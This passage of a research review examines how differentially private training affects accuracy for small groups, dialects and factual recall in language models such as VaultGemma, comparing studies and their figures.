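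The decomposition requires only a loss smooth enough to have a slope and a curvature. To prove which group clipping hurts more, Tran and colleagues also assume that each group's loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), which is not true of neural networks. Their condition compares the groups' gradient lengths, weighted by group size, and is very hard for a small group to meet. Even if the MNIST network satisfied the assumptions, the 8s would need an average gradient length of more than 3,000 to meet the condition, given the other digits' average of 11. Their measured average was about 110. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, the theorem does little to explain why clipping hurts small groups, which is the case that most needs explaining.

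### Does direction matter more than length?

Esipova and colleagues argue that gradient length matters mainly because clipping unequal gradients changes the direction of their average. The MNIST figures show how large this change could be. Suppose that the gradients of the 8s all point north and those of another digit all point east. Before clipping, 2.3 eights with gradients of length 110 contribute about 258 to the north, and 28 examples of the other digit with gradients of length 11 contribute about 307 to the east. The combined step points 40 degrees north of east, so it improves the model on both digits. Clipping reduces the contributions to 2.3 and 28, so the step points only 5 degrees north of east. Per unit of distance moved, the model's progress on the 8s falls from 0.64 to 0.08, while its progress on the other digit rises from 0.77 to nearly 1.

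In ordinary training, the long gradients of a rare group partly make up for its small numbers. Clipping shortens those gradients and so removes this compensation. If it shortened every gradient by the same factor, the average gradient would keep its direction, and a higher learning rate could make up for the lost length. Esipova and colleagues therefore consider long gradients harmless as long as clipping doesn't change the direction of the average. They also regard noise as less serious, because it has no preferred direction and tends to cancel out, whereas errors in direction build up.

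They tested this on MNIST without any noise. One network took steps in the correct direction but with the shortened length that clipping would produce, and it recognised 93.5% of the rare 8s. Another took steps in the clipped direction but with the original length, and it recognised 84.1%. For the 2s, the figures were 99.0% and 96.8%. Wrong directions were worse for accuracy than short steps, especially for the 8s.

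This comparison may exaggerate the harm, because a long step in the wrong direction can do more damage than a short one, and real clipping also shortens the steps. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, clipping caused errors in both length and direction, yet without noise it lowered accuracy on the 8s by only 4 points. Esipova and colleagues acknowledge that there are other ways to separate length from direction and that none separates them completely. Their stronger evidence comes from a second experiment that included noise, where scaling the gradients more evenly recovered much of the lost accuracy at the same ε. A plausible explanation for both sets of results is that clipping shifts the model's updates away from what the rare group needs, and noise then keeps the group's weakened signal from correcting the error.

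Esipova and colleagues also criticise Tran and colleagues' condition for using the lengths of the gradients but not their angles. On census data, that condition failed to identify the group that clipping hurt more at every step of training, while a condition based on angles came close to the measured difference. The proof of the newer condition still assumes a convex loss. Both analyses consider one step at a time, and the damage from single steps does not simply add up to the accuracy lost by the end of training.

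### What a small network can learn

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, avoid the assumption of convexity by studying a very simple network and very simple data. Each example has two parts. One contains a feature, a fixed pattern that reveals the right answer, and the other contains random material that is irrelevant to the task. Each of the two classes has a common feature and a rare one. The authors prove an upper bound on the loss for each group, in which the part due to privacy is proportional to

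1 / (F · Λ · γ)

F is the strength of the group's feature divided by the noise that DP-SGD adds, Λ is the clipping factor (the clipping bound divided by the typical size of the group's examples), and γ is the group's share of the data. A group therefore has a worse bound if its feature is weak, clipping shortens its gradients more, or it is rare.

This agrees with the batch arithmetic. With the noise that DP-SGD adds in practice, and for a network of fixed size, the expression becomes proportional to

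(σ / b_g) · (1 + r/‖u‖)

where b_g is the number of the group's examples in a batch, ‖u‖ is the strength of its feature, and r is the typical size of the irrelevant part. The first factor is the earlier signal-to-noise ratio turned upside down. The second grows when the useful pattern is faint compared with everything else in the example.

Xu and Chen tested the theory on artificial data. The group with the strongest feature (‖u‖ = 4) made up 44% of the examples, and the group with the weakest (‖u‖ = 0.5) made up 11%. The irrelevant part had a typical size of 2. Under the formula, the privacy term is about 13 times larger for the weakest-feature group, with a factor of 4 due to the group's smaller size and 3.3 due to its weaker feature. In the experiment, groups with stronger features had lower losses, and the gaps between groups grew as the noise increased.

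So Xu and Chen give group size a direct role that Tran and colleagues' experiments did not find. They also treat noise as a lasting source of error, because a longer training run needs more noise per step to keep the same ε. Their analysis relies on restrictive assumptions, including that features don't overlap, that each feature is much stronger than the noise, and that every batch contains a fixed share of the whole dataset. The bounds leave out constants, so they can't predict how many points of accuracy a real group would lose. Xu and Chen leave transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to future work.

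The theory also covers unusual examples within a class. At ε = 3, the MNIST digits that a private network got wrong were more often badly written ones. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, study such cases using a similar two-layer network but allow more than two classes. Xu and Chen treat everything outside the main feature as irrelevant, whereas Zhang and colleagues let it contain further clues about the class. An ordinary network can memorise these clues and use them on other unusual examples, as in Feldman's theory. In private training, clipping slows this memorisation at every step and noise disrupts what the network has already stored, so error is higher on unusual examples than on the data as a whole. A model trained this way could learn the most typical forms of a minority dialect but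 not the less usual ones.

### Why large groups can lose too

In some datasets, the larger group loses more accuracy. Xu, Du and Wu trained private models on two sets of census records. In the Adult dataset, men outnumbered women by about two to one, but accuracy fell by 7.4 points for men and 2.8 for women. In a Dutch dataset with almost equal numbers, it fell by 15.3 points for men and 4.7 for women, even though the ordinary model had been more accurate for men. So neither a group's size nor its accuracy without privacy reliably predicted how much accuracy it would lose.

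Xu and colleagues explain this with a limit on how far the private gradient for a group can differ from its true gradient. For one batch, the expected error is at most

(noise / b_g) + (average length by which clipping shortens the group's gradients)

The first term is large for small groups. The second depends on the length of a group's gradients and can be large for a group of any size. On MNIST, both terms were large for the 8s. In both census datasets, men had plenty of examples, but their average gradient was much longer than women's, which Xu and colleagues attribute to factors such as the complexity of the men's data. Long gradients may be partly a result of lost accuracy as well as a cause, since a group that the model has not learned keeps producing them.

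Variety within a large group can also weaken its signal. The best-case ratio of 35 for the 2s holds only if all 28 of them in a batch push the network the same way. If a group consists of ten equally common kinds of example, each pushing in its own direction, a batch has on average only 2.8 of each kind, and the ratio for each is about 3.5, almost as low as for the rare 8s. A large community that writes in many local varieties could be in this position.

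A small group can lose little accuracy if its data is distinctive and uniform. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models to classify photographs of plants and animals, the private model still recognised reptiles well, even though they were among the less common classes.

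## How consistent is the harm to groups and dialects?

DP-SGD often widens the gaps between groups, but the size of the effect varies greatly, and in some datasets the larger group loses more. Researchers have studied faces, census records and online comments much more than dialects. The best-known dialect experiment dates from 2019 and used a shortcut that limits what we can learn from it.

### Tweets in two dialects

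Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a small neural network to label tweets as positive or negative. They used 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, half positive and half negative in each dialect. They compared an ordinary model with two private ones, at ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99. All three labelled the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly, but the private models did much worse than the ordinary one on the African-American English tweets.

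After two days of training, a private model with ε below 10 still had not matched the ordinary model, so the researchers added a shortcut to make the task easier. They gave each tweet a 90% chance of receiving one of four special emojis, determined by the tweet's dialect and whether it was positive or negative. A model that relied only on the emojis, and guessed when there was none, would be right about 95% of the time in either dialect.

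Each emoji for the standard dialect appeared in about 27,000 training tweets, and each one for African-American English in about 450. The private models therefore had trouble learning a rare symbol even though it was a perfect clue, much as the private MNIST network did with the rare 8s. This result is relevant to real dialects, which have their own words that a model may rarely see. But it does not show that the private models failed to learn the grammar or vocabulary of African-American English, because a model could do well on this task without learning either.

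The emojis also kept the two dialects artificially separate. Nothing a model learned about the common emojis helped it with the rare ones, whereas real dialects share most of their words with the standard language. A private model might therefore perform better on real dialect text than this result suggests, though it might also perform worse, since few real words are clues as reliable as the emojis.

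### Faces and Reddit posts

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a similar pattern in photographs. They trained a model to classify faces as male or female, using 29,500 images of people with lighter skin and 500 of people with darker skin. DP lowered accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. However, those 500 images came from a different collection, so differences between the photographs may have contributed to the larger drop. The test set had 5,000 images in the same proportions, so it included only about 83 darker-skinned faces, and each misclassified face lowered that group's accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points.

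An experiment on guessing people's ages avoided the problem of mixed sources by using 60,000 images from a single collection. It compared 72 groups, each a combination of age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups. The groups with the lowest accuracy in the ordinary model also lost the most accuracy when the researchers added DP.

Their Reddit experiment is closer to how language models work. They trained a next-word prediction model on posts by 80,000 users, using federated learning and applying DP to each user's whole contribution. Because they could include only 100 users in each round of training, ε was above 10, a weak privacy guarantee.

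Private and ordinary models both predicted about 18% of words correctly, but the private ones used a smaller vocabulary and favoured very common words. Common words account for most correct predictions, so a model can stop using many rarer words and lose hardly any average accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that posts of common words produce small, similar updates, which clipping and noise weaken less than the larger updates from more varied posts.

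The results for individual users were less consistent. The private model was less accurate for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words, about equally accurate for people with larger vocabularies, and much more accurate for people with very small ones, who posted mostly emojis and symbols. The researchers had replaced everything outside the 50,000 most frequent words with a single placeholder, which was easy to predict. This step would also have removed any dialect spelling outside those 50,000 words, with or without DP.

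### Four tasks and two ways of training

Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, tested DP on a wider range of tasks, with ε at about 10, 5 and 1. Their models detected hair colour in celebrity photographs, distinguished blog posts about technology from posts about the arts, judged the sentiment of British and American product reviews, and used recordings of companies' earnings calls to predict how much their share prices would fluctuate. The groups differed by gender and, for the blogs and reviews, also by age. The photographs were grouped by gender and hair colour, and the smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of about 163,000 images.

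They also compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. Group DRO therefore requires a group label for every training example. The table shows the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, in percentage points of accuracy for hair colour and in points of F1 for the rest. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses correct items or includes wrong ones.

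| Task and training | No DP | ε ≈ 10 | ε ≈ 5 | ε ≈ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ordinary | 55.6 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 77.0 |
| Hair colour, group DRO | 51.4 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Blog topic, ordinary | 10.8 | 14.9 | 14.0 | 13.6 |
| Blog topic, group DRO | 7.8 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| British reviews, ordinary | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

With ordinary training, DP widened the gap in all three tasks. For hair colour and blog topics, most of the harm appeared at the weakest privacy setting, and stricter settings changed little. Average scores reflected almost none of this. At ε ≈ 1, overall accuracy on hair colour fell only from 95.4% to 93.2%, while the gap grew by 21 points. In the share price task, the only one where the model had no public pretraining, the average error barely changed, but the gap in error between male and female executives nearly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.57.

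The results were very different with group DRO, where DP almost closed the gap on hair colour, although overall accuracy fell to 87.3%. Hansen and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the noise in DP-SGD, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. Group DRO works poorly without some such limit, because a large network can fit every group's training examples perfectly and still fail on new members of the smallest group.

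They report that DP made group DRO fairer on four of the five datasets, counting British and American reviews separately. Hair colour is the only convincing case. For blog topics at ε ≈ 1, the gap was 7.7 points instead of 7.8, which is well within the variation between runs. For the American reviews, the F1 score fell from 89.9 to 34.2, so the model performed badly for every group. In the share price task, the gap grew even with group DRO.

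### Comments about six groups

In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model with 109 million parameters, to detect toxic comments at ε values from 0.5 to 9. One dataset, Jigsaw, had about 216,000 training comments, and the other, from UC Berkeley, had about 27,000. The groups studied are the people a comment mentions, not the people who wrote it, so the experiment does not test how well the model understands a group's own language.

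Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows how far AUC fell for each group between ordinary training and training at ε = 0.5.

| Group mentioned | Jigsaw training comments | AUC lost | Berkeley training comments | AUC lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
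| Men | 6,562 | 0.097 | 3,157 | 0.081 |
| Women | 7,589 | 0.079 | 7,157 | 0.067 |
| Transgender people | 445 | 0.008 | 1,126 | 0.033 |
| White people | 5,119 | 0.063 | 2,337 | 0.057 |
| Black people | 3,270 | 0.081 | 3,671 | 0.036 |
| Asian people | 640 | 0.016 | 1,038 | 0.069 |

In Jigsaw, the two smallest groups lost the least. The ordinary model scored 0.098 better on comments about men than on comments about transgender people. DP reduced that gap to 0.010, almost entirely by making the model worse on comments about men. In the Berkeley data, the loss had no clear relationship with group size. The figures for the smallest groups are uncertain because the Jigsaw test set contained only 26 toxic comments that mentioned transgender people.

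Islam and colleagues also calculated the chance that a toxic comment about other people scores higher than a harmless comment about a given group. With private training, that chance fell by 0.082 for transgender people and by 0.098 for Black people on the Jigsaw data. A moderation system built on the private model would be more likely to remove harmless comments about transgender people, even though the model ranked comments within that group almost as well as before.

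Equalized odds, which compares groups' rates of false alarms and missed cases, improved for most groups under strict privacy. For comments about Black people in Jigsaw, the score rose from 0.777 to 0.901, where 1 means the rates are the same as for everybody else. Islam and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the model missing more toxic comments about every group. The model caught 64% of toxic comments across the whole Jigsaw test set, down from 81%, and 37% in the Berkeley data, down from 62%.

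### When the majority loses more

In the census experiments by Xu and colleagues, DP reduced accuracy more for men than for women. In the Dutch data, at ε = 2.66, it even made the model less accurate for men than for women. The ordinary model classified 80% of men and 77% of women correctly, while the private model classified 65% of men and 73% of women correctly.

On the Adult dataset, the private model at ε = 3.1 predicted income correctly for 88.4% of women and 68.7% of men. According to figures from Demelius and colleagues, 88% of the women and 69% of the men in this dataset earned less than $50,000, so a program that predicted a low income for everybody would have had almost the same accuracy. Women probably lost little accuracy because that prediction was right for most of them. If the private model did work this way, it was wrong about nearly every woman with a high income, so its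 small loss of accuracy for women is poor evidence that it learned their data well.

### Does better tuning remove the disparity?

Developers choose a learning rate, a batch size and other settings before training a model. In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier researchers often chose settings suited to ordinary training and then added DP. In their view, these unsuitable settings may partly cause the disparities.

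They tested this on five tabular datasets covering income, employment, bar exam results and re-arrests. For each dataset, they trained an ordinary model with its best settings, a private model with those same settings, and a private model with settings chosen for DP. They compared AUC across every combination of race and sex, including the smallest groups.

Tuning for DP made the private models much better. On COMPAS, a re-arrest dataset, overall AUC was 0.690 without privacy, 0.535 with reused settings and 0.686 with tuned ones. On three of the five datasets, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was smaller in the tuned private model than in the non-private one. On the California income data, one of these three, the gap was 0.255 without privacy, 0.350 with reused settings and 0.223 after tuning. The tuned private model had a wider gap on the other two datasets, including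 Adult, where it rose from 0.126 to 0.184.

These gaps are hard to measure in some groups because the groups were so small. Adult had only 60 test records for women in its American Indian and Eskimo category. Tuning also weakens privacy, because every trial run reveals something about the data. The final private models had ε = 5, but Santana de Oliveira and colleagues calculated a total of ε = 27 when they included tuning. At that level, the formal guarantee allows one record to multiply the probability of a result by about 500 billion. Their calculation is deliberately cautious, and Demelius and colleagues cite research that found much less leakage from tuning in practice.

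Demelius and colleagues then tested the argument on six datasets at ε = 5. Four were tabular, one contained photographs of faces, and one was MNIST with most of its 8s removed. With reused settings, DP significantly worsened 29 of the 65 differences between groups that they could measure. They did not adjust their tests for the number of comparisons, but chance alone would produce only about three such results.

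The result often depended on the measure used. DP widened the accuracy gap on four datasets and the AUC gap on four, but only three datasets showed both. In the employment data, where people with vision difficulties made up 2% of the records, DP widened the AUC gap but not the accuracy gap.

Tuning for DP improved overall performance on every dataset but did not reliably reduce the disparities. In COMPAS, the accuracy gap between men and women was 4.9 points without privacy, 11.5 with reused settings and 2.7 after tuning. However, tuning improved on a model that had learned almost nothing. With reused settings, the private model was right only 55% of the time, while always predicting "no re-arrest" would have been right about 52% of the time.

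On the image datasets, however, tuning did not narrow the gap. In the photographs, the gap between people with and without glasses was 5.4 points without privacy, 9.1 with reused settings and 9.3 after tuning. In MNIST, the gap between 2s and 8s was 8.8, 33.4 and 36.3 points under the same three conditions. For the bar exam data, the paper lists tuning as an improvement, but its detailed figures show the accuracy gap growing from 2.2 to 9.2 points, so either the listing or the figures are presumably wrong.

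Demelius and colleagues also re-analysed the earlier results and found that reused settings significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of the five datasets, and that tuning removed the effect on one of those two.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues claim only that DP does not necessarily increase unfairness, and they warn that their results cover only tabular data. In the later paper, the disparities that remained after tuning were largest in images. Neither paper tested text. Islam and colleagues used the same learning rate and a batch size of only 64 for both ordinary and private training, so unsuitable settings may also explain part of their result.

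Tuning settings for differentially private training is still worthwhile when the privacy budget allows it. Among settings tuned this way, those with similar accuracy also had similar gaps between groups. Settings taken from ordinary training had much less predictable effects.

### The studies compared

| Study | Data and groups | ε | Measure | Effect of DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Tweets, two dialects | 3.87 and 8.99 | Accuracy | Larger loss for African-American English |
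| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Faces, skin colour | Below 10 | Accuracy | Larger loss for darker skin |
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Reddit posts, size of vocabulary | Above 10 | Next-word accuracy | Mixed |
| Hansen and colleagues | Photographs, blogs, reviews and earnings calls, by gender and other traits | About 1 to 10 | Accuracy, F1 or error | Wider gaps with ordinary training, mixed with group DRO |
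| Islam and colleagues | Comments that mention six groups | 0.5 to 9 | AUC | Loss for every group, not always largest for the smallest |
| Islam and colleagues | The same comments | 0.5 to 9 | Equalized odds | Mostly narrower gaps, with more toxic comments missed |
| Xu and colleagues | Two census datasets, men and women | 3.1 and 2.66 | Accuracy | Larger loss for men |
| Santana de Oliveira and colleagues | Five tabular datasets, race and sex | 5, or 27 with tuning | AUC | After tuning, narrower gap on three and wider on two |
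| Demelius and colleagues | Four tabular and two image datasets | 5 | Accuracy | Wider gap on four, which tuning removed on one |

### Dialects and current models

Only one of these experiments compared dialects, and its network had 4.7 million parameters, about 200 times fewer than VaultGemma. Newer tests of how DP affects a model's command of a dialect are hard to find. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compared VaultGemma with two ordinary models from the same family on ten benchmarks, none of which covered dialect. It found that the effect of DP on social bias depended on the test. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that private fine-tuning increased gender bias, which is also a separate question from command of a dialect.

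Tests for dialect bias already exist for ordinary models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes one in which models rate pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The tweets in each pair have the same meaning, but one is in Standard American English and the other in African-American English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer, and found them about 4% less accurate on African-American English. Researchers could run similar tests on a private model and an ordinary one trained on the same data. They could also simply compare how well the two models predict text in each dialect, which would show how much DP itself had worsened the private model's predictions.

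The 2019 experiment is a poor guide to what they would find because African-American English made up 1.6% of its tweets, a much larger share than in major training datasets. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates of between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in those datasets. At those shares, a batch would need between about 1,300 and 33,000 documents to include as many examples of the dialect as there were 8s in the MNIST batches. Such batches would be far larger than any in the experiments above, but Tenorio and colleagues point out that private pretraining needs very large batches anyway. Each batch could therefore contain plenty of dialect text, and a large private model could still learn less from it than an ordinary model would.

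## What do private language models fail to learn?

Private training seems to reduce a language model's factual knowledge more than its general skills. Researchers have found that private models recall fewer facts from their training data than similar ordinary models, and often make false statements instead. A private model also showed weaker stereotypes on some tests, but a model can have weaker stereotypes about a group without knowing more about it.

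### VaultGemma's training and abilities

Most evidence about private pretraining comes from VaultGemma, which Google pretrained at ε ≤ 2 for each 1,024-token sequence. In May 2026, Tenorio and colleagues called it the only public large language model pretrained with DP-SGD. In a June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, VaultGemma developer Sinha (2026) still used it as the example of DP at production scale.

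According to *VaultGemma*, Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles that it had used for its Gemma 2 models. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. Even a dialect that supplied one in every 100,000 sequences would appear about five times per batch.

Google's researchers describe VaultGemma as roughly equal to ordinary models from five years earlier. The table compares its percentage scores on five tests with those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and the largest version of GPT-2. The tests are among those listed in *vaultgemma 1b*, Google's documentation page for the model.

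| Test | Task | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag | Choose how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-e | Choose answers to easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| PIQA | Choose the sensible way to do something | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

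VaultGemma did worst, relative to Gemma 3, on TriviaQA, the test that depends most on recalling facts. On PIQA, which has two options per question, guessing would score 50%, and VaultGemma's lead over guessing was about two thirds of Gemma 3's. That share fell to 39% on HellaSwag, which has four options, and to 28% on TriviaQA, where guessing scores almost nothing.

Google's researchers write in their announcement of *VaultGemma* that if a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. They do not say how many sequences are enough.

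### Recalling Wikipedia articles

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested VaultGemma's knowledge in more detail. Each model received the title of a Wikipedia article and wrote the article. Another language model then split the result into short factual claims and checked each one against the real article. The FactScore is the percentage of claims that the real article supports.

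The researchers used 124 articles about AI, 231 about science and a random sample of 250 older articles. The table gives the average FactScore for each set.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | AI | Science | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | Gemma 2 data | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | Gemma 3 data | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion | Gemma 2 data | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
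| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | Web pages up to 2019, without Wikipedia | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma scored below both ordinary Gemma models on every set, and on the science set it did no better than GPT-2 XL. The science articles all date from after 2020, so GPT-2 XL cannot have been trained on them, and its 39.1 points must have come from general knowledge and plausible guesses. VaultGemma's training data probably included many of the articles, but given its score, it may have learned very little from them.

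VaultGemma did much better than GPT-2 XL on the AI articles. One likely reason is that thousands of web pages are about subjects such as ChatGPT, but few are about "Telemedicine in Nepal" or "Zodletone Mountain", both in the science set. Ramesh and colleagues did not count how often each subject appeared in the training data, so this explanation is an inference.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of DP, because no ordinary Gemma model matches VaultGemma in both size and training data. Gemma 3 1B is the same size but has different training data, and Gemma 2 2B has the same source data but twice as many parameters. Ramesh and colleagues assume that the training data of every Gemma model probably included the test articles. Gemma 2's data can't have included all of them, because it came out in 2024 and some of the AI articles describe products from 2025, such as GPT-4.5. Gemma 3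 may therefore do better on the AI articles simply because its data is newer. The science gap is better evidence of an effect of DP, since the two ordinary Gemma models scored almost the same on science despite their different sizes and data.

Comparing private and ordinary models of equal size can also understate how much private training limits what a model learns. Ramesh and colleagues cite research on how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computation. For one large amount, the best private model had about 100 million parameters and the best ordinary one about 10 billion. Without private training, a developer could therefore use the same computation to train a much larger model, which would probably know more.

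### Learning new facts in fine-tuning

Ramesh and colleagues could make a closer comparison in fine-tuning. They used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, whose pretraining data ends in 2020. They fine-tuned it, with and without DP, on the AI and science articles and 20,000 other Wikipedia articles. To save computation, they trained only a small set of added parameters. They also fine-tuned a version without DP on other articles only, to show how much the model gains from practice with Wikipedia's style.

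| Version of GPT-J | AI | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Other articles only, no DP | 30.3 | 52.6 |
| All articles, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| All articles, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| All articles, no DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |

Without DP, including the AI articles raised the FactScore by 7.4 points over the version trained only on other articles. The gain was 3.5 points at ε = 16 and 1.3 at ε = 8. For science, the gain was 3.5 points without DP and about 1 point with either privacy budget. These effects are small, and the difference between ε = 16 and no DP on the AI articles was not statistically significant in a topic-by-topic comparison. The private and non-private models also differed in batch size and number of epochs.

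Private fine-tuning did not damage what GPT-J had already learned. On older articles from its pretraining data, it scored 30.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 29.5 after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 30.6 at ε = 8. If a model learned facts about a community in ordinary pretraining, private fine-tuning would probably not erase them, but it would make new ones harder to learn.

The automatic scores are only a rough guide to accuracy. Five computer science students checked claims from 30 of the AI topics and often agreed only weakly with the automatic checker. Still, among the articles with higher FactScores, they judged that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims, compared with 32% of the private model's at ε = 16.

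### Why the models invent facts

The private versions of GPT-J mostly did not leave out facts they had failed to learn. At ε = 8, they made about 10.2 claims per AI article, compared with 11.1 for the ordinary version. They also repeated some of the same false claims across several articles on a topic. For example, they described AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, as a shooter video game and named game studios for it. The ordinary model also made an error, writing that people use AlphaEvolve to generate molecular structures.

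Ramesh and colleagues looked for an explanation in the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. They measured how widely a model spreads them with

effective vocabulary size = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. If four tokens have a probability of 25% each, the result is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2. Private fine-tuning increased this number, and a stricter privacy budget increased it further. The private models were less certain about what should come next, so they were more likely to choose a wrong name or date.

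A flatter distribution can leave a model just as accurate, because the right token may still be the most likely one. So the researchers compared the sets of tokens that made up the top 90% of each model's probability. The private and ordinary models shared about 70% of the combined tokens on the older articles and about 62% on the new ones. The researchers suggest that DP moved probability towards wrong answers on the new articles. However, the ordinary model had also learned more from those articles, so the two models would have disagreed more about them anyway.

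A much simpler model shows how noise can directly create false facts. The researchers invented statements that each link a person, a food and a place, and declared 2,000 of the 25,000 possible combinations true. They trained the model on 200 true statements by counting which word followed which. Those statements could contain at most 200 of the 1,000 possible pairs of person and food, so at least 800 pairs had a count of zero. The researchers then added random noise to every count and set negative results to zero. The noise would have made about half of the zero counts positive, and the model then treated those pairs as possible. More noise led to more false statements.

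This experiment builds on a theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which Ramesh and colleagues summarise as

rate of false statements ≳ share of facts seen once − miscalibration

Miscalibration is the distance between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies of the facts. If 30% of the facts in the training data appear exactly once, a perfectly calibrated model will produce false statements at least about 30% of the time. Miscalibration can lower this minimum, for example if the model assigns too much probability to facts in its training data. Noise also causes miscalibration, but it makes false statements more common because it spreads probability over statements absent from the training data.

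Standard fluency tests can miss this problem. Text from the private versions of GPT-J often had lower perplexity (it was more predictable) than text from the ordinary version, even though its claims were less accurate. A developer who checked only perplexity could conclude that private training had not harmed the model.

### How often must a fact recur?

Ramesh and colleagues also tested how much repetition a private model needs to learn a fact. They trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs on 30 invented facts, such as "the capital of Zephyria is Mordath", which no model could already know. They split the facts into six groups of five, which appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 and 60 times per epoch. They counted a group as learned if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least 50%.

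| ε | Repetitions needed per epoch | Total over 15 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| No DP | 1 | 15 |
| 1,311 | 7 or 30 | 105 or 450 |
| 30 | 60 | 900 |
| 13 | Not learned at 60 | Not learned at 900 |
| 6 | Not learned at 60 | Not learned at 900 |

At ε = 1,311, the paper first reports 30 repetitions for the pretrained GPT-2, but later reports 7 for that model and 30 for a GPT-2 trained from scratch. The 7 is more likely to be right, since the appendix also describes the pretrained model as learning at lower frequencies. An ε of 1,311 provides no meaningful privacy guarantee, so even a little noise seems to have made learning harder. The model trained from scratch learned none of the facts at strict privacy budgets.

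Private training at ε = 13 and below erases facts in the strict sense. Without noise, the pretrained model learned a fact from one repetition per epoch, but with noise it could not learn one from 60. The privacy guarantee does not explain this failure, because group privacy places no useful limit on what a model can learn from that many repetitions.

The threshold of 60 does not carry over to large models. With one sentence per repetition, the training set had 580 sentences, so a fact repeated 60 times made up about 10% of it. Training ran for only about 136 steps, with 64 sentences per batch. DP-SGD usually works badly with so little data and such small batches. VaultGemma clearly learned many facts that make up far less than 10% of its training data.

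A rough calculation gives a minimum for VaultGemma. Its 13 trillion tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, and the number and size of its batches imply that training used each one about four times. Suppose a fact appears in k sequences, and each appearance pushes the model in the same direction by the full clipping bound C. Ignoring changes in the learning rate, the total push is about 4.1 × k × C. Over 100,000 steps, the noise in that direction adds up to about

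0.614 × C × √100,000 ≈ 194C

The push equals the noise when k is about 48. If the fact accounts for only a tenth of each sequence's gradient, the k required rises to about 480. In the earlier example of the village's founder, the guarantee alone would allow learning from four pages.

Reaching this minimum may not be enough. At ε = 13, GPT-2 did not learn an invented fact repeated 60 times per epoch, even though the same calculation gives a push 110 times as large as the noise. Noise in all the other directions may have disrupted such a short training run. Nobody has measured how many sequences a fact must appear in before VaultGemma can recall it.

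### Facts known mainly to small communities

None of these experiments tested facts about minority groups. What follows is an inference from the relation between repetition and private learning.

Private pretraining probably favours facts that many people write about. VaultGemma would probably fail to learn about a village festival that appears on only 20 pages, even though its privacy guarantee would allow the model to learn about it. An ordinary model might fail too, so differential privacy most threatens facts that appear on enough pages for an ordinary model to learn but too few for a private one.

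A fact's chance of being learned also depends on choices unrelated to its importance. VaultGemma's training data, for example, repeated documents from some sources more often than others. If curators give national newspapers more weight than local newsletters, the newspapers' facts are repeated more and get less privacy protection. Republishing a document widely has a similar effect, unless data cleaning removes the copies.

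Facts about a small community may also be harder to learn because the model has learned less about related subjects. In the GPT-2 experiment, pretraining seems to have reduced the number of repetitions the model needed. A model that has already learned about a region's towns, families and customs may need fewer examples to learn about one more festival there. This would mostly help communities that already have plenty of text.

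The tendency to invent facts could do additional harm. If VaultGemma wrote a fluent but false description of a festival, it would misrepresent the community that celebrates it. Outsiders could not easily recognise the mistake, whereas readers would notice a missing description and look elsewhere.

### Do weaker stereotypes mean better knowledge?

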